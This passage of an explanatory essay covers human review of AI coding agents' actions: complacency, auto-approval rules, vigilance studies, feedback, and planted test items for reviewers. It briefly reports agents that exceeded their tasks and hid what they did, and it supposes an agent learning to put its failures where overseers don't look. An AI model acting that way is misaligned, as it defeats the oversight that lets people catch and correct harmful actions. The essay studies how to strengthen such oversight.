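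These figures don't show why people did it. Some users may trust the agent, while others may be tired of the interruptions, and Anthropic says many set up blanket rules for convenience. Others may have been working in a sandbox. Rules also stay in place until somebody removes them, so the share of users with a rule can grow even if nobody becomes more trusting. That persistence is the main danger, because a developer who has written a blanket rule will not see an alarming command that even a complacent reviewer might notice.

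### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents makes all this worse, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, and its user has to get on with the job while checking the agent. The user copes by taking shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes the tests. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work, and beginners may never learn it well enough to judge the agent.

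Companies train and evaluate AI systems partly on how users respond, which can create a feedback loop. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the company counts that approval as a success, training will favour plans that are confident and easy to skim. Those plans make the next user less careful, so approvals become an even worse guide to quality. This can happen without any developer intending it. An agent that could predict what its overseer would not inspect might even learn to confine its failures to those areas.

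Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They agree in part with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but say that people rarely study explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. Others object that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that such agents depend on advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

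Decades of research into automation strongly support the claim that attention fades, but the evidence for lasting damage to people's abilities is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. However, writing an essay is a different task from checking an agent, and lower brain activity during an easier task may only mean that people were making less effort. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on users' own accounts of losing focus. A direct test would follow the same reviewers for a year and measure whether they got worse at recognising harmful actions even when they were trying.

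The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Auto mode may weaken it in Claude Code because users click through fewer decisions, but it gives them even less practice.

### When checking less is sensible

Developers who check a reliable agent less have more time to think about whether the software does what customers need. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people who knew more about the task gave the agent more work at a time. A novice's instruction typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve. People who knew more also succeeded more often. By the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge.

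Experts hand over the most work, which suggests that doing so isn't simply carelessness. But Anthropic measured whether people achieved what they wanted, and the web shop session would count as a success by that measure because its tests passed and its code was committed. An AI model also rated people's expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether they corrected Claude, so the ratings may reflect how well a session was going.

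In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that as people gained experience with Claude Code, the share of sessions in which they auto-approved every action doubled, but they also interrupted more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

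The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same results less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since 9% is nearly twice 5% but still leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted. Part of the rise may also have happened without users objecting more, because a user who sees prompts can stop an action by refusing it, while a user who has switched them off can only interrupt.

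In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five reasons that Anthropic lists. Users were watching to some extent, but perhaps mostly for delays and misunderstandings. People who are good at noticing that an agent has misunderstood them may still miss a command that does the right job but also destroys something else.

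Harder tasks also got less supervision. On Anthropic's public API, the service through which companies build their own agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Even so, people who relied on agents sensibly would check more where mistakes are more likely or more serious. Anthropic has since described stepping in only when needed as fallible too, because users have to be technical and attentive enough to notice that an agent has gone off track, and this gets harder as they run several agents at once.

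### How much trust a track record earns

A reviewer can calculate how long a clean record should be before they stop reading. If a share p of an agent's actions is harmful, the chance of seeing n harmless actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. After n harmless actions, the reviewer can therefore be fairly confident that the harm rate is below 3/n, which is about 3% after 100 actions and 0.1% after 3,000.

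Reading an action is worth the time if

p × H × cost of a miss > time spent reading,

where H is the reviewer's hit rate. The table assumes ten seconds of reading and a 90% hit rate, and ignores false alarms. The last column uses Anthropic's figures of about four turns in a typical session and ten actions per turn.

| A miss costs | Reading stops paying off below a harm rate of | Clean actions needed | Sessions |
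|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.9% | 160 | 4 |
| 100 minutes | 0.19% | 1,600 | 40 |
| 1,000 minutes (two working days) | 0.019% | 16,000 | 400 |
| 10,000 minutes (a working month) | 0.0019% | 160,000 | 4,000 |

Someone who has used an agent for 750 sessions without damage has a good case for no longer reading commands that could destroy two days' work, but not those that could destroy a month's. New users have a much weaker case. They see at most about 2,000 actions in their first 50 sessions, which justifies skipping the approval prompts only if a mistake would set them back about two hours. Yet they already let the agent run fully automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. They may be working on projects where nothing valuable is at risk, or relying on what others have told them about the agent.

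These numbers make the agent look safer than its record justifies, because they treat all actions as alike and assume that the user would have noticed any harm. Thousands of harmless file reads are no evidence that an agent will delete folders safely, and a leaked password may go unnoticed for months. A record also becomes less informative when the company replaces the model behind the agent, as AI companies now do every few months.

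Sensible reliance differs from complacency in that reviewers check more when the stakes are higher. Mitchell and colleagues suggest three signs of complacency that a company could look for: reviewers may spend less time on each action while approving as many as before, take no longer over complicated actions than over simple ones, or stop asking for more information when more is at risk. The first sign is ambiguous because practice also makes people faster, but the other two are stronger evidence. A developer who glances at a hundred test runs but opens the folder before approving `rm -rf` has learned where the agent can be trusted, unlike one who spends a second on every prompt. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data would also mean monitoring staff. Reviewers who know that the company times them can also wait before they click.

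## What feedback does for detection

A company that wants its reviewers to catch more harmful actions could tell them after each decision whether they were right, show them a score from time to time, or urge them to try harder. The first two show reviewers how well they are doing, and psychologists call this kind of feedback "knowledge of results." People also call urging feedback, but it doesn't give reviewers that information.

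According to Klein and Feltmate, telling people how they were performing in Mackworth's clock test reduced or removed the decline in detection, but urging them on did not.

Urging people to do well has worked somewhat better in later research. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota had students search 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a tumour. Students who first read an emotive passage about saving lives missed fewer tumours than those who read a neutral one, and raised no more false alarms. Signing a pledge to do their best helped students searching for letters, but not those searching mammograms. Each group had only 20 people, so the mixed results may be due to chance.

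### A score after every block

*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) reports three experiments on giving people regular scores. Students watched characters flash up for 40 milliseconds each, about one a second, and had to press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. Each block lasted about a minute and a half and contained 90 characters, 15 of them zeros. Everyone then had a ten-second pause, during which one group saw an accuracy score for the block (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) and the other saw only that the block had ended.

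The first experiment had 595 students and five blocks, and the second had 99 students and ten blocks. In the table, the changes in hit rate and criterion come from the trend lines that Robison and colleagues fitted. The change in sensitivity is the average change in d′ from the first block to the last, divided by how much that change varied between people.

| | No scores | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Nine minutes** | | |
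| Hit rate | Down 13 points | Down 2 points |
| Sensitivity | −0.60 | About 0 |
| Criterion (c) | Stricter by 0.24 | Stricter by 0.10 |
| **Eighteen minutes** | | |
| Hit rate | Down 23 points | Down 7 points |
| Sensitivity | −1.09 | −0.40 |
| Criterion (c) | Stricter by 0.37 | Stricter by 0.15 |

Students who saw scores also caught more zeros overall, by about 6 percentage points in the shorter experiment and 13 in the longer one. Their false-alarm rate was about one point lower in the shorter experiment and no different in the longer one.

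Robison and colleagues write that scores eliminated the decline in sensitivity in both experiments, but their figures show only that scores slowed it. Sensitivity still fell in the longer experiment. In the shorter one, it rose after students saw their first score, then fell by 0.27 between the second and fifth blocks, compared with 0.50 for students without scores. Because the zeros were all equally hard to see, the results can't show whether scores helped students recognise zeros or just kept them looking at the screen.

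The third experiment found no benefit from feedback. It used the 18-minute task with 281 students at the University of Notre Dame, in three groups that saw scores throughout, only for the first half, or never. Detection fell in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them in hits, false alarms, sensitivity or criterion.

Robison and colleagues think cognitive ability explains the difference. Notre Dame admits about 12% of its applicants, while the two universities in the earlier experiments admit 81% and 90%. Its students scored more than a standard deviation higher on three reasoning tests than those in the first experiment. When Robison and colleagues added reasoning scores to their analysis, they found that feedback helped the students with the lowest scores most and those with the highest hardly at all. Perhaps the most able students already notice when their attention is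 lapsing.

That may be right, but Robison and colleagues looked for this pattern only after the third experiment had failed. The Notre Dame students also got worse over time, so there was a decline for feedback to prevent. Of these students, 69% saw scores in the first five blocks, compared with 51% of the students in the first experiment. Robison and colleagues don't mention adjusting for university. If they didn't, some of the difference between universities could have looked like an effect of feedback.

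If ability does matter, feedback may help expert developers less than beginners. Feedback could also take much longer to gather, because harmful actions may be far rarer than the zeros in the students' task, which made up one character in six. If 0.1% of an agent's actions are harmful, a reviewer would have to read 15,000 of them to meet 15 harmful ones. That would take about 42 hours at ten seconds each, whereas the students got their first score after 90 seconds.

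### Trying harder, stopping more or learning more

Feedback might motivate people, lead them to set a better criterion, or teach them what a signal looks like. If it only motivates them, false feedback should help as long as they believe it, and the benefit should fade once the feedback stops. Neither should happen if it works by teaching.

The evidence is mixed on whether feedback improves detection by teaching people. Robison and colleagues cite three studies from the 1960s in which false feedback improved performance, which teaching can't explain. Teaching also can't easily explain their own results, because a score for a whole block doesn't show which characters a student got wrong. But they also describe soldiers who trained with feedback to spot improvised bombs and later did better than others on a test without feedback, although their detection still declined during the test. Several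 older studies also found a lasting benefit, but one did not.

Al-Shargie and colleagues note that feedback on both hits and false alarms gives people information about what signals look like. This information probably matters more for reviewing commands than for spotting zeros, because everyone already knows what a zero looks like. A reviewer who learns from feedback that `npm run analyze` sent data to an outside server can watch for that trick later.

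Robison and colleagues doubt that motivation is the main reason scores help, because students with and without scores rated their motivation about the same. This evidence is weak because students in the first two experiments rated their motivation before they had seen a score. They rated it again later only in the third experiment, where the scores didn't help.

Kunar and colleagues ran experiments in which students searched mammograms for cancer and some received false scores. After each block, some students read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. These students missed fewer tumours than students who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell mammograms with tumours from those without did not change, so the feedback had made them more willing to report a tumour. They also took longer to answer that there was none. Students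 who read that they were doing better than average rated their effort and motivation higher than the students given bad scores did, but they performed no better than students without feedback.

In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues gave students falsely bad scores for false alarms as well as misses. These students raised more false alarms than those without feedback, with no clear reduction in misses. Telling people they are making too many mistakes of both kinds doesn't show them how to tell a tumour from healthy tissue. A company shouldn't lie to its reviewers, but it could try to get the same shift in criterion by telling them the real consequences of a miss.

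Robison and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people don't notice their performance slipping until they see a score. In one older study, asking people to rate their own performance reduced the decline about as much as real feedback did.

Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked may be more useful than asking how confident they are, though. In the study of silent defects, programmers fixed 28% of them before seeing their first results and 51% afterward, but their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the 16 programmers who caught one silent defect and missed another rated themselves, on average, 0.9 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. People who generally gave themselves high ratings were not more thorough than others, so a company would have to compare each reviewer's rating with that reviewer's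 usual one.

### How accurate feedback can increase misses

When signals are rare, people who get feedback after every item mostly learn that nothing was there. Caruso and colleagues found that people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target when targets are rare, and that this shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments with such feedback than in those with no feedback. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost zero to nearly two standard deviations. They found no reliable effect of periodic scores, but all six of those comparisons came from a single publication.

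They also describe two very similar experiments by Wolfe, Van Wert and colleagues, in which people missed more rare targets when they got feedback after each item. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested experts and novices on blood cells. Both groups became less willing to call a cell cancerous when cancerous cells were rare, but only if they got feedback. Wolfe found the same pattern with images of skin lesions in *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), and people who had received feedback on rare lesions remained less willing to report them in the next block.

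The good team from the earlier examples shows how lopsided such feedback would be. Complete and accurate feedback would tell it each day that, of 10,000 actions, it had

- rightly approved about 9,790 actions
- rightly stopped 9
- wrongly stopped about 200
- wrongly approved 1.

For each correction about a miss, the team receives 200 about wrong stops. If the reviewers gave every correction equal weight, they would stop fewer actions, even if a miss cost the company 1,000 times as much as a wrong stop.

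Feedback can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which Wolfe and his colleagues interrupted long periods of rare targets and no feedback with short periods when targets were common and people received feedback. People became more willing to report a target and stayed that way when targets were rare again.

### What reviewers find out from ordinary work

Reviewers of agent actions get very incomplete feedback. The table shows what a developer who answers permission prompts is likely to learn without help from the company.

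| Decision | At the time | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a harmless action | The work moves on | Nothing |
| Approves a harmful action | The work moves on | Perhaps damage, perhaps nothing |
| Refuses a harmless action | A delay | Usually nothing |
| Refuses a harmful action | A delay | Usually nothing |

When a developer approves an action, the task moves forward whether or not the action was safe. When the developer refuses one, the agent usually tries something else, so the developer never sees what the refused command would have done. Preventing a disaster therefore feels much the same to the developer as holding up a harmless test run.

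Damage may take months to appear, as with the web shop's invoices, which nobody misses until an accountant asks for them. Some agents make the damage harder to find. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes only cases that somebody discovered, lists 44 in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and took steps to avoid detection or conceal what it had done.

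Baggage screeners and radiologists also can't know how often they have missed something. In *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) tried to make up for this by marking the parts of an image that a person had already looked at, but the marking didn't help.

Learning only from known outcomes makes reviewers look better than they are. If a share s of the missed harmful actions comes to light, a team with hit rate H will appear to have a hit rate of

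H / [H + s(1 − H)].

If one in ten misses is discovered, a team that catches 90% of harmful actions will appear to catch 99%, and a team that catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, will appear to catch 61%.

Missing outcomes can also lead reviewers to set the criterion too high. The best criterion depends on how common harm is, and reviewers who judge this only by visible damage will think harm is rarer than it is. If one miss in ten is discovered, the good team will see damage about once every ten days, although it faces ten harmful actions a day, so its estimate would be a hundred times too low. Even an estimate ten times too low would make β ten times too high and raise the cut-off by ln(10)/d′, or about 0.7 standard deviations for this team. Its hit rate would fall from 90% to 72%, and it would miss about 1,000 harmful actions a year instead of 365. The most noticeable change would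 be the drop in wrong stops, from 200 a day to about 30. People usually adjust by less than the formula implies, so the real effect would probably be smaller, but in the same direction.

### Feedback that a company could add

#### Incident reviews

When damage does come to light, a company can trace it back to the prompt that somebody approved. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and Zappa (1995), in *The detectability of breast cancer by screening mammography*, similarly reviewed the previous mammograms of 134 women with breast cancer, all of which had been reported as negative. They attributed 12% of the cases to screening errors, in which somebody had overlooked suspicious signs or the image was poor. Another 26% showed minimal signs, and 54% showed no visible cancer.

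A company could sort approved prompts in the same way. If the prompt clearly showed the danger, the company should tell the reviewer. If it showed only `python3 setup.py`, the company needs a better prompt, and nobody would learn anything from blaming the reviewer. Danger is easier to see in hindsight, so a fairer test would be to mix the prompt with harmless ones and show them to a colleague who doesn't know which one caused the damage.

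Feedback depends on good records. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners care whether they can work out afterwards what an agent did, and Data & Society (2026) calls such auditing a necessary but limited oversight practice. An obvious limit is that incident reviews cover only harm that somebody noticed.

#### Second opinions on a sample

A second person could look for the rest by rechecking a random sample of approved actions, with more time and better information. Rechecking 500 of the good team's 9,791 daily approvals would take almost an hour and a half at ten seconds each. Even if the second person never missed a harmful action, they would find one only about once every 20 days. For a team that catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, the same sample would turn up a missed one every two or three days. Sampling can therefore expose a bad team within weeks, but it gives a good team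 very little feedback. Checking a larger share of deletions and outgoing messages would help if most of the harm is there.

Rechecking the actions that reviewers stopped is much less work, because the good team stops only about 209 a day. But about 22 in every 23 of those stops are wrong, so a company that gave feedback only on stops would teach its reviewers to stop fewer actions. It should also tell reviewers about the harmful actions they missed, and report the consequences of both wrong stops and misses.

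#### Scores on items with known answers

The quickest way to give reviewers a score is to include actions that the company already knows are harmful or harmless. The company can then calculate both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate without waiting for damage. This can work without reviewers noticing, as it did when Evans and colleagues added mammograms to a clinic's caseload. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (2026) reports similar advice for companies that check AI output, which is to plant errors occasionally and share the detection results anonymously with the whole team.

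The formula for the score matters, because reviewers who try to maximise it will adjust their criterion to suit it. Robison and colleagues subtracted the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. A reviewer with a d′ of 3.3 gets the highest score on that formula by catching 95% of harmful actions and wrongly stopping 5% of harmless ones, which would mean nearly 500 wrong stops a day for the company. A more general score is

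H − kF,

where F is the false-alarm rate and k is the weight on false alarms. As a reviewer loosens the criterion, H and F both rise, and the score peaks where each extra point of F adds exactly k points to H. This happens where the likelihood ratio equals k, so the company should set k to its own β. If 0.1% of actions are harmful and a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, k is about 10. The same reviewer would then do best by catching about 84% and wrongly stopping just under 1%.

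Scores also need to be based on enough test items. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 15 has a measured hit rate of 80%, but the true rate could easily be between 55% and 93%. If the next score is 9 out of 15, the reviewer may have become careless or may have been unlucky. Weekly scores therefore make more sense for a team than for one person, unless each reviewer sees many test items.

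## Planting test items in the stream

A company can't reliably measure how well reviewers detect harmful actions unless they see enough of them, and they won't if only one action in a thousand is harmful. The company can add artificial signals, which are harmless items that look harmful, and calculate the share that reviewers catch (the hit rate). These items could also make harm seem more common, so that reviewers demand less evidence before they stop an action. The evidence that planted items measure detection well is stronger than the evidence that they improve it.

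### Extra signals in vigilance experiments

Garvey, Taylor and Newlin tried the idea in 1959, in *The Use of "Artificial Signals" to Enhance Monitoring Performance*, and Baker followed in 1960 with *Maintaining the Level of Vigilance by Means of Artificial Signals*. Both papers reported that the extra signals helped.

*Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973) describes a 1964 experiment in which Wilkinson tested how much feedback mattered. People spent an hour a day telling 0.5-second tones from 0.37-second tones against background noise. In some sessions Wilkinson added 40 extra signals identical to the real ones, and gave people full, partial or no feedback. The extra signals improved detection, and people detected more of the real signals with feedback than without it. False alarms also increased. Adding identical signals had in effect raised the prevalence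 of signals, which loosens the criterion for reporting one.

In a later two-hour experiment with 82 students, planted signals identical to the real ones raised detection of the real ones. Real signals made up 2% of the items and planted signals 8%.

Reece cites a 1965 study by Budin in which a few dummy signals steadied people's performance but many made it decline more over time. This result may not apply to test items for reviewers, because dummy signals in experiments of this kind often needed no response. In Reece's own experiment, artificial signals became more frequent during the session while real ones stayed equally common, and the usual decline disappeared. A company could copy this by planting more test items late in a session, when reviewers have got used to finding nothing.

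### Short bursts of common targets

Test items can also be given outside the live stream. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried in their 2007 luggage experiments to stop people missing rare targets. These included having two people search together, forcing people to slow down, and adding common targets in the hope that people would then find the rare ones too. Only one method raised detection of rare targets. It added short bursts of common targets, with feedback, between long stretches in which targets were rare, and false alarms rose as well.

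Caruso and colleagues think people used the bursts to estimate how common targets were overall, because they got feedback only during the bursts. Schwark and colleagues produced a similar shift by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. Using bursts avoids this deception, since the targets in them are actually there.

For agent review, a burst could be 40 recorded actions at the start of a shift, half of them harmful, with the answer shown after each. At ten seconds per action, this would take about seven minutes, and it wouldn't interrupt anyone's work or deceive anyone. But it isn't clear how long the benefit would last. In the 2013 experiment with newly trained airport screeners, the improvement carried over from Hopkin's "jackpot" set of bags to the next set, a much shorter period than a working week. Colquhoun and Baddeley found in the 1960s that people who had practised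 with signals in 18% of items caught more signals in a later session than people who had practised with 2%. But when signals in the later session were rare, the performance of the 18% group declined more steeply. A burst may need repeating every hour or so, and no one has tested the interval on commands.

### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have planted test items on a larger scale than anyone else. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, which adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent, and it would also record their responses.

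Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works:

1. The system picks a passenger's bag at random and merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other banned item into the picture. Airports usually do this to between 1% and 4% of bags.
2. The screener inspects the picture as usual and presses a button if something looks suspicious.
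3. The screen shows immediately whether the system had added an item.
4. If it had, the screener inspects the same bag again without the added item. If it had not, staff search the bag.
5. The system records a hit or a miss. In the EU, screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold must do extra training.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many test items it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. To do this, they randomly split each screener's events into two halves and checked how closely the scores on the two halves matched.

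Reliability grew with the number of test items as an old formula from psychology, the Spearman–Brown prediction, says it should. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

About 100 items gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. By the formula, 200 would give 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and ideally more than 0.9. The average screener met 345 test items in half a year. That was enough for 0.8, but fell just short of 0.9 in all eight half-years.

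Over the four years, the number needed for 0.7 roughly doubled, from 93 to 189. Screeners were catching more of the fictional items, and when nearly everyone scores above 90%, small differences between people are mostly luck. The screeners may have improved or come to know the images. If all images came up equally often, a screener would have seen each one about once in three years, so any familiarity would have been with the type of object or the look of a fake more than with the picture itself.

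Screeners' scores on fictional weapons weakly predict how well they catch real ones. Buser and colleagues compared these scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real banned items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose score on fictional items was one standard deviation above the average had nearly 50% better odds of catching the item in a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier comparison by Mitroff and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

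Screeners also caught a larger share of planted items than of the real ones used in covert tests, so a 90% score on planted items overstates how many real weapons a screener would catch. Some planted items are too easy to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues, in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. After correcting for the mix of easy and hard images, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. A knife might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray but 8% for bags, which held more objects that could obscure an added weapon. Screeners who learn to spot these flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

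Neither team compared airports that plant images with airports that don't. Their work supports using the scores to compare people and periods, but it can't show that planting makes anyone catch more real weapons. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* came closer to testing this in simulated breast screening, and found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. That is a demanding comparison, because a second screener doubles the work. If test cases did equally well, they would be much less work, but the result gives no reason to expect them to do better than a second screener.

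An airport can also collect the scores and not use them. In 2016 the GAO, the US government's audit office, found that some American airports had not reported their screener detection data for 2009 to 2014. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, said they did not systematically analyse the results for national trends.

### Changing what reviewers get feedback on

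In the best experiment on whether planted items change decisions about other items, Epping and colleagues had 290 users of DiagnosUs, a medical labelling platform, sort images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. A third of the images had known answers, and users learned after each of these whether they had been right. They got no feedback on the other two thirds, of which 20% were cancerous for every user. Of the known-answer images, 20% were cancerous for some users and 50% for others. Users competed for prizes of up to $30, based only on how they sorted the known-answer images. They couldn't tell which images these were until they had answered.

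When 20% of the known-answer images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images and wrongly flagged about 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer cancerous cells but wrongly flagged more healthy ones, and the two error rates were much closer. Epping and colleagues conclude that companies can reduce misses by choosing which items people get feedback on, without changing the real stream.

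For example, someone who misses 37% of cancers and wrongly flags 12% of cancer-free images has a d′ of about 1.5. If d′ stays the same and the two error rates become equal, both are about 23%. Among 1,000 images, 200 of them cancerous, this person would then find 28 more cancers and raise 88 more false alarms. Most hospitals would accept about three more false alarms for each extra cancer found.

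The experiment changed more than the feedback. In the balanced groups, 30% of all the images were cancerous, compared with 20% in the others. The prizes also rewarded people for treating cancerous cells as common, because half of the images that counted toward them were cancerous. If a company wants fewer misses, it hardly matters which of these changes caused the effect, since planted items with a score attached would make all three. The cause does matter if the company hopes to get the effect from a few planted items and no score.

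Epping and colleagues also found a way to use the known answers without changing how people decide. Half of the users gave a probability that the cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. The known-answer images showed by how much each person's probabilities needed correcting, with the formula

log-odds after correction = a × (log-odds before) + b,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)] and the known answers determine a and b. Correcting each person separately backfired, and individuals then missed 58% of the cancerous cells. Averaging nine people's corrected probabilities still gave figures that were too low. Among images with an average of roughly 29% to 43%, about three quarters really were cancerous. But applying the formula again, this time to the nine-person average, cut the group's misses to about 9%, with only about 3% false alarms. A simple majority of nine yes-or-no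 answers missed 28%.

Those figures are much better than any shift in the criterion could produce, because nine people's judgements contain more information than one person's. Few companies could have nine people read every agent action, though they might for the few that could destroy a database. They would also have to allow for prevalence, because if the planted set contains far more harmful actions than the real stream, a correction based on it will make every real action look too dangerous.

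### How many items to plant

If a stream of N actions contains s harmful ones, the number of test items needed to raise the prevalence to q is

(qN − s) / (1 − q).

The table applies this to the company with 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, at ten seconds of reading per test item.

| Planted per 1,000 actions | Prevalence | Planted per day | Extra reading per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | None |
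| 20 | 2.1% | 200 | 33 minutes |
| 110 | 10% | 1,100 | 3 hours |
| 998 | 50% | 9,980 | 28 hours |

Planting twenty test items per thousand actions is close to what airports do and takes a team little time. Matching the balanced feedback on DiagnosUs throughout the stream would double the work.

The company's benefit from spending 33 minutes a day depends on how strict its reviewers are to begin with. Raising the prevalence from 0.1% to 2.1% makes harmful actions about 21 times as likely relative to harmless ones, so the cut-off should drop by ln(21)/d′, according to the formula for the best criterion. People tend to adjust about half as much as they should. If the reviewers do the same, the good team and a team like Anthropic's testers would change as follows. The testers' 0.1% false-alarm rate is a guess, as before.

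| | Before planting | After planting | Extra wrong stops per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good team | Catches 90%, wrongly stops 2% | Catches 96%, wrongly stops 5.5% | About 600 |
| Very strict team | Catches 13.6%, wrongly stops 0.1% | Catches 37%, wrongly stops 1% | About 40 |

If a miss is as bad for the company as 100 false alarms, planting test items is well worth it for the strict team but a mistake for the good one. The good team already stops actions as often as it should, so test items would only make it stop too many harmless ones. A company that doesn't know which kind of team it has should plant a few items to find out before it plants many.

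That is a question of measurement, and the numbers needed are larger than one might expect. With n test items and a measured hit rate H, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[H(1 − H)/n].

If reviewers catch 80% of 100 planted items, the margin of error is 8 percentage points, so the true hit rate is probably between 72% and 88%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take more than 1,500 items. If the 100 items are split equally among four kinds of harm, the margin for each kind is 16 points, which is barely precise enough to show that reviewers spot stolen keys less often than deleted folders.

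A reviewer who catches all 60 test items could still have a miss rate as high as 5%, because someone who misses 5% of harmful actions has almost a 5% chance of catching 60 in a row. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 test items without a miss, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000, so no company will be able to show in this way that one person almost never misses.

If 20 of every thousand actions are planted test items, a full-time reviewer who reads six actions a minute would see 100 of them in about 14 hours of reading. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day would need 100 working days, so the company should score developers as a team. A team of twenty would see 100 test items in a five-day week.

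The score also measures how people behave while the company is testing them. Epping and colleagues therefore advise using one set for monitoring, in which harmful items are as common as in real work, and another for feedback, in which they are as common as the company likes. At 0.1% prevalence, a monitoring set with 100 harmful actions would need 100,000 actions, or 278 hours of reading. A compromise that requires less reading is to plant only ten harmful items a day among the 10,000 real actions. This raises the prevalence to 0.2%, which should hardly change anyone's behaviour, and gives the team 100 test items in ten days.

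### Simulated phishing emails

Companies have also planted test items among their employees' emails, with discouraging results. Many send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate messages criminals use to steal passwords, and show a short training page to anyone who clicks the link.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. They randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training page or to no training. Employees who got training failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who got none. Most of those shown a training page spent very little time on it.

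*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who fell for a simulated phishing email were shown a training page. The page did not make them more resistant, and it may have made them more likely to fall for later emails. One possible reason is that a page from the security department reassures people that somebody is looking after them.

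These experiments are far larger and more realistic than the laboratory studies, so anyone who wants to plant fake commands for developers to review has to explain why the result would be different. Part of the explanation is that the experiments tested the training page, not the fake emails. People who weren't shown the page also received fake emails, so the comparison can't show whether receiving them made anyone more watchful. But it does give reason to doubt that people learn a lot from one short lesson after each mistake.

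The fake emails were also rarer than the fictional weapons shown to airport screeners, which appear in 1% to 4% of bags. If an employee gets 50 emails on each of 170 working days, ten fakes would make up about 0.1% of them. Tests this rare would do little to loosen anyone's criterion. The email tests also gave feedback mainly to people who clicked, whereas a screener who catches a fictional gun learns of the success immediately.

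The comparison with airports is also imperfect, because screeners are paid to look for weapons. Office workers read email to get something else done, just as developers answer permission prompts to get on with their code. The phishing results are therefore a stronger warning about developers than about full-time reviewers. Lain and colleagues had more success with a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees kept using it throughout the 15 months, and together they reported new phishing campaigns quickly, even though many individuals would have missed them.

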